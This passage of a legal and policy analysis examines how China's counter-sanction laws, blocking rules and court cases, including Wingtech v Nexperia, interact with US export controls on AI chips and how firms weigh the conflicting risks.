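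The countermeasures list can also serve as a bargaining tool. In August 2025 China listed two Lithuanian banks in response to EU sanctions on two Chinese financial institutions. The EU announced on 23 April 2026 that it was lifting those sanctions, and China removed the banks the next day. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* (2026) presents this as proof that such measures work. The timing looks like an exchange, but a case involving two small banks is weak evidence that listings could change US controls on AI chips.

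### Decree 834 and interrupted supply

Article 15 of Decree 834 lets the government investigate foreign firms that harm China's supply chains by interrupting normal transactions with Chinese parties or discriminating against them. The government can then ban those firms from trading with China or investing there, and forbid Chinese parties to do business with them. People and companies in China must carry out these penalties. Managers of a foreign firm's Chinese subsidiary who fail to do so risk restrictions on leaving the country. Article 14 lets China respond to a foreign state with trade restrictions or special fees.

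Article 15 resembles the Unreliable Entity List, but a threat of substantial harm is enough to trigger it. CTILS suggests judging such threats by the test in Chinese anti-dumping rules, which requires the harm to be clearly foreseeable and imminent. A toolmaker's announcement that it would stop servicing a Chinese chip factory might meet that test while the factory was still running.

Debevoise's *China’s New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) concludes that China could use Article 15 to retaliate against foreign companies that refuse sales because of export controls. Lawyers disagree about how easily a refusal would fall under the article. On a broad reading, any supplier that ends an existing relationship without a contractual basis is at risk, whatever its motives. On a more cautious reading, officials should also consider industry practice, whether the supplier allowed a reasonable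 transition, and whether it singled out Chinese customers. On either reading, a contract that lets the supplier withdraw when it cannot obtain an export licence would help, but the supplier could still be accused of discrimination.

MOFCOM set out the procedure in June 2026. A Chinese company can file a complaint with evidence, and MOFCOM then decides whether to investigate. It considers the effect on the security, smooth flow and competitiveness of the supply chain. King & Wood Mallesons gives the example of a firm that stops supplying key components at a critical stage for non-commercial reasons, which describes many chip-control cases quite well. MOFCOM can inspect sites abroad unless the government there objects. It can close the case if the supplier removes the harm or reaches a settlement with the Chinese government.

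### Customer checks

To comply with the US rules, a seller of AI chips has to find out who ultimately owns the buyer, where the chips will go and, in some cases, who will rent them remotely. Much of this information is in China.

Article 13 of Decree 834 lets the authorities act against anyone who gathers supply-chain information in China in violation of Chinese rules. The Strategist's *There's value in supply-chain knowledge. China wants to control it* notes that the article applies only when another rule is broken, so asking a customer about its ownership is not illegal in itself. Those rules include China's Data Security Law, which forbids anyone in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies at their request without official approval, and the Personal Information Protection Law, which does the same for personal information.

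If a Shanghai company wants to buy Nvidia H200s, the January 2026 licensing policy requires the application to BIS to list remote users with ties to China. The buyer might give the names to the American seller in the ordinary course of business, but the seller would then pass them to BIS, which enforces the controls. Chinese officials could treat this as a transfer to foreign law enforcement, even though the seller asked for the names and the buyer provided them to get the chips.

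Debevoise thinks ordinary due diligence is unlikely to fall under Article 13, but Squire Patton Boggs, in *China's New Supply Chain Security Regime* (2026), sees a legal risk even in routine compliance checks. CTILS found no public case in which the authorities had punished a company for answering a foreign business partner's routine questions. Some of the caution stems from a 2023 case in which China fined the Mintz Group, an American investigations firm, about $1.5 million under its Statistics Law, reportedly over supply-chain work on Xinjiang.

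The larger risk may come from customers that refuse to answer a seller's questions. Under US law, the seller is expected to treat unexplained gaps in the information a customer provides as a warning sign, and may have to decline the sale. The customer can then complain to MOFCOM that the seller has interrupted normal transactions.

### Decree 835 and firms outside China

Decree 835 gives the leading role to the Ministry of Justice. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”* (2026), the ministry considers whether a foreign measure violates international law, whether it harms China, and whether the foreign state has an "appropriate connection" with the conduct it is trying to regulate. Once the ministry identifies a measure as improper, no organisation or individual may carry it out or assist with it. The ministry can also order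 particular companies to stop complying.

A company that violates such an order can lose access to public contracts, foreign trade and cross-border data transfers, and may also be fined. An injured Chinese party can sue. The decree also creates a Malicious Entity List, separate from the Unreliable Entity List, for foreign parties that promote improper measures or help carry them out. Debevoise suggests that the word "promote" could cover lobbying. If so, a chip company that urged Congress to restrict a Chinese competitor might be at risk even if it never refused a sale.

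The decree leaves cases about Chinese trade with third countries to any other rules that cover them. CTILS takes this to mean that MOFCOM keeps those cases under the Blocking Rules and the Ministry of Justice handles the rest. A Malaysian company's refusal to sell to a Chinese one would therefore probably go to MOFCOM. The decree would suit a case in which a US rule stopped one Shanghai company from passing a server to another, since both companies and the server are in China and the American connection may be slight. China's own export control laws override the decree where the two differ.

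The ministry made its first finding on 15 May 2026, about a month after the decree took effect. The European Commission was investigating whether foreign subsidies had given Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, an unfair advantage in the EU, and had reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks. The ministry found that these demands were improper extraterritorial jurisdiction and forbade anyone to help carry them out. China intervened while the EU was still collecting evidence and had announced no penalty. BIS could meet the same response if it asked a Chinese bank or cloud company for records about the use of restricted chips.

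Lawyers disagree about whether such a finding binds firms outside China. Morrison Foerster describes the Nuctech ban as covering persons and entities within China. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) notes that the announcement addresses any organisation or individual, and says the decree "arguably" applies abroad. But it doubts that China would regard an EU request to a company in Europe as improper. Morgan Lewis points to Article 4, which asserts Chinese jurisdiction over acts with an "appropriate connection" to China, and warns that this could extend to decisions made at a foreign headquarters.

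The wording favours the broader view, because Decree 834 and the AFSL require only people within China to carry out Chinese countermeasures, while Decree 835 puts no such limit on its ban. In practice, China can enforce the ban mainly against companies with staff, assets or customers there. Nvidia or ASML could not ignore it, but a Malaysian operator with none of these probably could.

Neither the refinery order nor the Nuctech finding names a chip control, and King & Wood Mallesons' late August 2026 review lists no other order or finding. One reason may be that an order against chip controls would be harder to enforce. The refinery order works largely through banks and suppliers in China, which MOFCOM can fine. Companies that refuse to sell chips are usually in the United States, Taiwan or Southeast Asia, where MOFCOM would have to rely on threats to their business in China.

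## What firms do when the two laws conflict, and what this does to chip controls

### Huawei's Ascend chips

In May 2025 BIS and MOFCOM gave companies conflicting warnings about Ascend chips, the Huawei processors that compete with Nvidia's. On 13 May BIS warned in guidance that using them risked violating General Prohibition 10, the ban on knowingly dealing in items involved in an export control violation. On 21 May a MOFCOM spokesperson replied that anyone who carried out the guidance, or helped others do so, might be violating the AFSL.

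BIS presumes that Ascend chips fall under the foreign direct product rule and that nobody obtained the necessary US licences. Because BIS published this presumption to the whole industry, a company can no longer easily claim that it didn't know a violation was likely. BIS did the same in 2022, when it listed aircraft that had flown to Russia and warned companies not to service them. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) adds that BIS officials have told industry groups they would also apply the prohibition to anyone supplying other parts for a server that contains such a chip. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, considers the legal basis for this unclear, since those suppliers are not dealing in the chip itself.

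In its first press release, BIS said that using the chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. BIS soon removed those words, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance*, but kept the guidance. The deletion made little legal difference because General Prohibition 10 applies to foreigners abroad.

Suppose a German carmaker's subsidiary in Shanghai runs software on Ascend chips. Continuing to use them may violate US law as BIS interprets it in its guidance, but if the subsidiary stops because of that guidance, Huawei could sue it under Article 12 of the AFSL. Geopolitechs' *China Invokes its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Chip War* asks whether even a risk assessment, or a contract clause requiring suppliers to follow the guidance, would count as helping to carry it out. A company that has never used Ascend chips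 is in an easier position because it can choose Nvidia's for their performance, and Huawei would struggle to prove another motive.

### Three lawsuits under Article 12

The best-known Article 12 lawsuits give some idea of how Chinese courts treat companies that follow foreign restrictions, though none of them concerns the Ascend guidance.

The Nanjing Maritime Court (2026) describes its 2024 case as the first of its kind in China. A Chinese marine engineering company had built modules for a European customer's vessel. The US Treasury sanctioned the company five days after it finished the work, over an alleged role in a Russian project. The customer withheld the last $11.86 million and, according to Zhong Lun's *A Preliminary Study of Dispute Resolution Practice under China’s Anti-Sanctions Legal Framework*, told the builder to get off the sanctions list before it would be paid. The builder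 had the court seize the vessel, which was in China, and then sued. The court took the case even though the contract provided for arbitration. The customer obtained a Treasury licence to pay, and the parties settled within 39 days on unpublished terms.

The court had a ship it could hold, and the Treasury was willing to license payment for finished work. A Chinese company waiting for AI chips would often have neither advantage, because the supplier may have nothing in China worth seizing and BIS is much less likely to license the chips.

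The Shanghai Maritime Court's case directly involved US export controls. In October 2022 Ocean Network Express, a Singapore carrier, agreed to ship Hikvision surveillance equipment from Shanghai to Panama for Hikvision's Hong Kong subsidiary. Morrison Foerster, which worked out the parties' identities from public sources, reports that the manufacturer in Hangzhou was on the Entity List but the subsidiary was not. HSF Kramer, however, describes the Hong Kong company as the target of the US measures. When the cargo reached Panama, the carrier asked who would receive it. The subsidiary disclosed that some of the goods were going to Venezuela and Nicaragua but refused to give more details, and the carrier sent everything back to Shanghai.

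The court ordered compensation for the full value of the cargo, 4.99 million yuan (about $700,000), plus interest, and the judgment is final because nobody appealed. It held that refusing delivery out of concern about US sanctions counted as carrying out a discriminatory foreign measure, even though no US authority had ordered the carrier to refuse. It also held that Article 12 applies whatever law the contract specifies. The court probably didn't need to decide this, because it had separately found the contract's choice of Singapore law invalid. But the Supreme People's Court published the case as a model in June 2026, and lower courts generally follow such cases.

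US law may not have required the carrier's refusal. The Entity List restricts what others may supply to Hikvision, while the carrier was taking Hikvision's products to someone else. Squire Patton Boggs' *China’s first court decision rejecting compliance with foreign sanctions as a defence* therefore suggests that this was "over-compliance". The carrier had a better reason to worry about US rules on Venezuela and Nicaragua, which do not single out Chinese companies, but the court still rejected its defence.

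*Wingtech v Nexperia* is much larger and still unresolved. Wingtech, a Chinese electronics company, owns Nexperia, a Dutch maker of basic chips for cars and other products. BIS put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024. In September 2025, BIS issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended the list's restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by listed firms and would have covered Nexperia. The Dutch government then restricted major decisions at Nexperia, citing poor governance and risks to Europe's economic security. A Dutch court suspended Wingtech's founder as a director and put nearly all of Wingtech's Nexperia shares under an administrator. Orrick's *China’s Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law in Action* (2026) links these steps to US pressure, citing a record of talks between BIS and Dutch officials in June 2025. The record indicates that Nexperia would probably have had to replace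 the founder as chief executive to win an exemption.

In May 2026, Wingtech sued three Nexperia companies and three executives in a court in Dongguan, southern China. It is seeking 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) and wants the defendants to get the Dutch measures lifted or, failing that, to hand over Nexperia's subsidiaries without payment. *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, reports that the court froze about 2.14 billion yuan of assets, along with stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, before any trial.

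Both companies escalated their dispute in November. Nexperia claimed $2 billion from Wingtech and three others for allegedly setting up a rival supply chain in China (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). On 11 November the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw claims it had filed in Dongguan. Yicai Global's *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs* puts the maximum penalty for disobeying at €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the ruling has no effect in China (Global Times, 2026, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*).

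The Singapore carrier chose to send its cargo back, but Nexperia had to obey Dutch orders. If the Dongguan court still holds Nexperia liable, a supplier would struggle to defend itself by showing that its own government had refused an export licence. The Dutch penalties also give Chinese companies with assets in Europe a reason to hesitate before suing under Article 12.

### Comparing the two risks

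A wilful violation of the EAR can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. BIS can also impose a civil penalty of up to $374,474 (the level set in January 2025) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. The civil penalty applies to each violation, so the total can be large for a company that makes many shipments. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for supplying Huawei with more than seven million hard drives that BIS considered subject to the foreign direct product rule.

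A firm caught between the two governments can compare its expected losses. If it obeys China, its expected loss is p(US) × L(US), the probability that the United States punishes it multiplied by what it would then lose. If it obeys the United States, its expected loss is p(CN) × L(CN), the equivalent for punishment by China. On this measure, the firm should obey China only if p(CN) × L(CN) is larger.

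A supplier that obeys China might have a 5 per cent chance of losing $400 million to US penalties, an expected loss of $20 million. These numbers are invented, as are those in the table. If the supplier has $50 million at stake in China, it should switch from obeying the US to obeying China only if it thinks Chinese punishment is more than 40 per cent likely, because 40 per cent of $50 million is $20 million. If it has $1 billion at stake, the threshold falls to 2 per cent.

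| Invented case | Expected US loss | p(CN) needed with $50m at stake in China | p(CN) needed with $1bn at stake in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% chance of a $400m penalty | $20m | Over 40% | Over 2% |
| 5% chance of losing $4bn because US suppliers cut the firm off | $200m | No probability is high enough | Over 20% |
| 0.5% chance of a $400m penalty, because US law probably allows the deal | $2m | Over 4% | Over 0.2% |

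Chinese laws influence firms most when US law probably allows the deal, as it may have for the Singapore carrier, and least when the firm could lose its supply of American technology. An Entity List entry or a denial order could end the business of a data-centre operator that depends on Nvidia or a toolmaker that needs American parts.

The sum also leaves out the profit from the sale, the risk of Chinese measures against local staff, and prison, which managers cannot treat as a cost to the company. It assumes firms care only about average losses, when many would pay a lot to avoid even a small chance of ruin. Perhaps most importantly, nobody knows the probabilities. China has brought few cases, but it could make p(CN) look much higher by punishing one or two prominent chip companies.

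Business surveys are of little use for estimating how likely firms are to be punished. In the US-China Business Council's 2025 survey, about 40 per cent of member companies reported harm from US export controls, including lost sales and a reputation as unreliable suppliers. These companies were losing business in China because of the controls themselves, whether or not a Chinese court or ministry punished them for complying.

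### Foreign law as an excuse, and other ways out

A firm that violated US export controls because Chinese law forbade it to comply would have a weak defence in the United States. US courts do sometimes excuse conduct that a foreign government compelled. When American buyers sued Chinese vitamin C producers for fixing prices, MOFCOM told the court that Chinese law had required them to. The US Supreme Court held in 2018 that courts should consider such statements respectfully but need not accept them. An appeals court still dismissed the case in 2021 because of the conflict with Chinese law. But that was a private antitrust suit. In an export control case the US government would invoke national security, and Geopolitechs expects the courts to side with the government.

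Blocking statutes rarely compel a sale. In *United States v. Brodie* (2001), a case about sales to Cuba, a federal court in Pennsylvania rejected the defence that foreign law had compelled the sales. Canadian, British and EU laws forbade companies to obey the US embargo but did not require anyone to sell to Cuba.

According to Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order*, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned in May 2026 that anyone who obeyed an order from China's commerce ministry protecting five oil refineries could face secondary sanctions.

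Firms therefore look for ways to avoid the conflict:

- **A US licence** removes it completely, as in the Nanjing case. For chips this depends on BIS, which may well refuse.
- **A Chinese exemption** can release a foreign firm's Chinese subsidiary from a prohibition order, but not from Article 12.
- **A separate Chinese subsidiary** can make its own decisions without American staff or the parent's systems. This may work for a payment in yuan that avoids American banks. It does not help with an Nvidia chip, which stays under the EAR.
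- **A commercial reason**, such as a customer's poor credit or a shortage of stock, means that the firm is not carrying out a US measure at all. The reason has to be genuine, and internal emails may reveal if it isn't.

Contract wording can help somewhat. Stephenson Harwood's *Sanctions, Export Controls and Other Trade Restrictions* recommends replacing clauses that let a party withdraw over any sanctions concern with narrower ones. The parties would first have to look for lawful alternatives, such as licences, and the supplier would escape liability only if the law prohibited performance. A narrower clause should at least stop an overcautious compliance department from cancelling contracts that US law allows. It is not a safe defence, however, because Squire Patton Boggs thinks Chinese courts may disregard sanctions clauses altogether.

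### The effect on chip supply

Chinese laws probably weaken US controls slightly. Many companies used to refuse any deal with a Chinese firm on a US list, even when the listing covered only some goods or securities. Article 12 makes that practice legally risky, and law firms now advise clients to check what US law forbids before they refuse. A company on the Entity List could therefore keep shipping, banking and supplies of uncontrolled parts that cautious foreign firms might otherwise withdraw.

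The controls usually do forbid the sale of advanced chips, so there is less over-compliance to discourage. A Chinese court can award damages against the seller and freeze its assets in China, but it cannot make a foundry in Taiwan or a server company in Malaysia ship anything. A supplier that loses in court may prefer to pay damages, which cost it less than losing American technology would, and the customer would still not get the chips. Similarly, the Chinese company HY Energy sued Citibank and JPMorgan this year over about $40 million frozen under US sanctions, and the banks might pay damages without the US government changing anything.

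China's counter-sanction laws could even reduce supply to Chinese customers. A foreign company that expects a lawsuit if it cuts off a Chinese customer has a reason not to take that customer on. It can also keep fewer assets in China so that Chinese courts have less to seize.

Damages could still influence policy if they became large enough to make American companies lobby against the controls. The awards so far are too small for that. Wingtech's claim is large, but it is against a Dutch company over Dutch measures.

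### The exchange over rare earths

China has had more success by restricting its own exports. The Affiliates Rule took effect on 29 September 2025. Ten days later, China announced broad new controls on rare earths, which manufacturers need for products such as magnets and electronics. After presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea, the two governments agreed to suspend both sets of restrictions for a year. Squire Patton Boggs reports that China also promised general licences for exporting rare earths, gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to American users. The US suspension began on 10 November, six weeks after the rule took effect.

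In the Nexperia dispute, China stopped the company's Chinese operations from exporting certain finished parts after the Dutch government intervened. The Dutch government suspended its order in November 2025, after talks with China and the United States. Wingtech's lawsuit has frozen assets but has not restored Wingtech's control of Nexperia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the US suspension until 10 January 2027. Business Standard's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10* (2026) reports that China extended its pause on new rare-earth controls to the same date. The wider truce also covers tariffs, so the US suspension cannot be attributed to rare earths alone. But the rare-earth controls threatened American manufacturers directly, and the US government could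 end that threat by suspending its own rule.

This leverage also has limits. The Affiliates Rule was new, and the truce left the main chip controls in place. On 16 November 2026, a week after both governments extended the truce, BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips in overseas data centres.

### China's response to the remote-access rule

China's foreign ministry responded the next day, calling the rule economic coercion and "long-arm jurisdiction", according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM accused the United States of interfering in normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. It threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

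MOFCOM's complaint comes close to the third-country test in the Blocking Rules, but MOFCOM did not announce a prohibition order. In its reported statement, it threatened Washington but did not warn companies, as it had over the Ascend guidance, that compliance might violate the AFSL.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes a warm meeting that left the dispute over AI chips unresolved. China does not appear to have taken formal action against the rule by early December. It has good reason to wait, because the two presidents are due to meet again that month and the truce expires on 10 January.

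If China does retaliate, it may do so as it did in August 2026, when it responded to US restrictions on Chinese telecoms and other technology. China Daily's *Measures unveiled to counter US curbs* (2026) reports that MOFCOM put six US entities on its countermeasures list and tightened controls on drone exports to the United States. MOFCOM accused the six of assisting US sanctions over Xinjiang, a separate dispute from the technology restrictions. A chip company could therefore avoid every unnecessary refusal and still be put on a Chinese list because of something the US government did.
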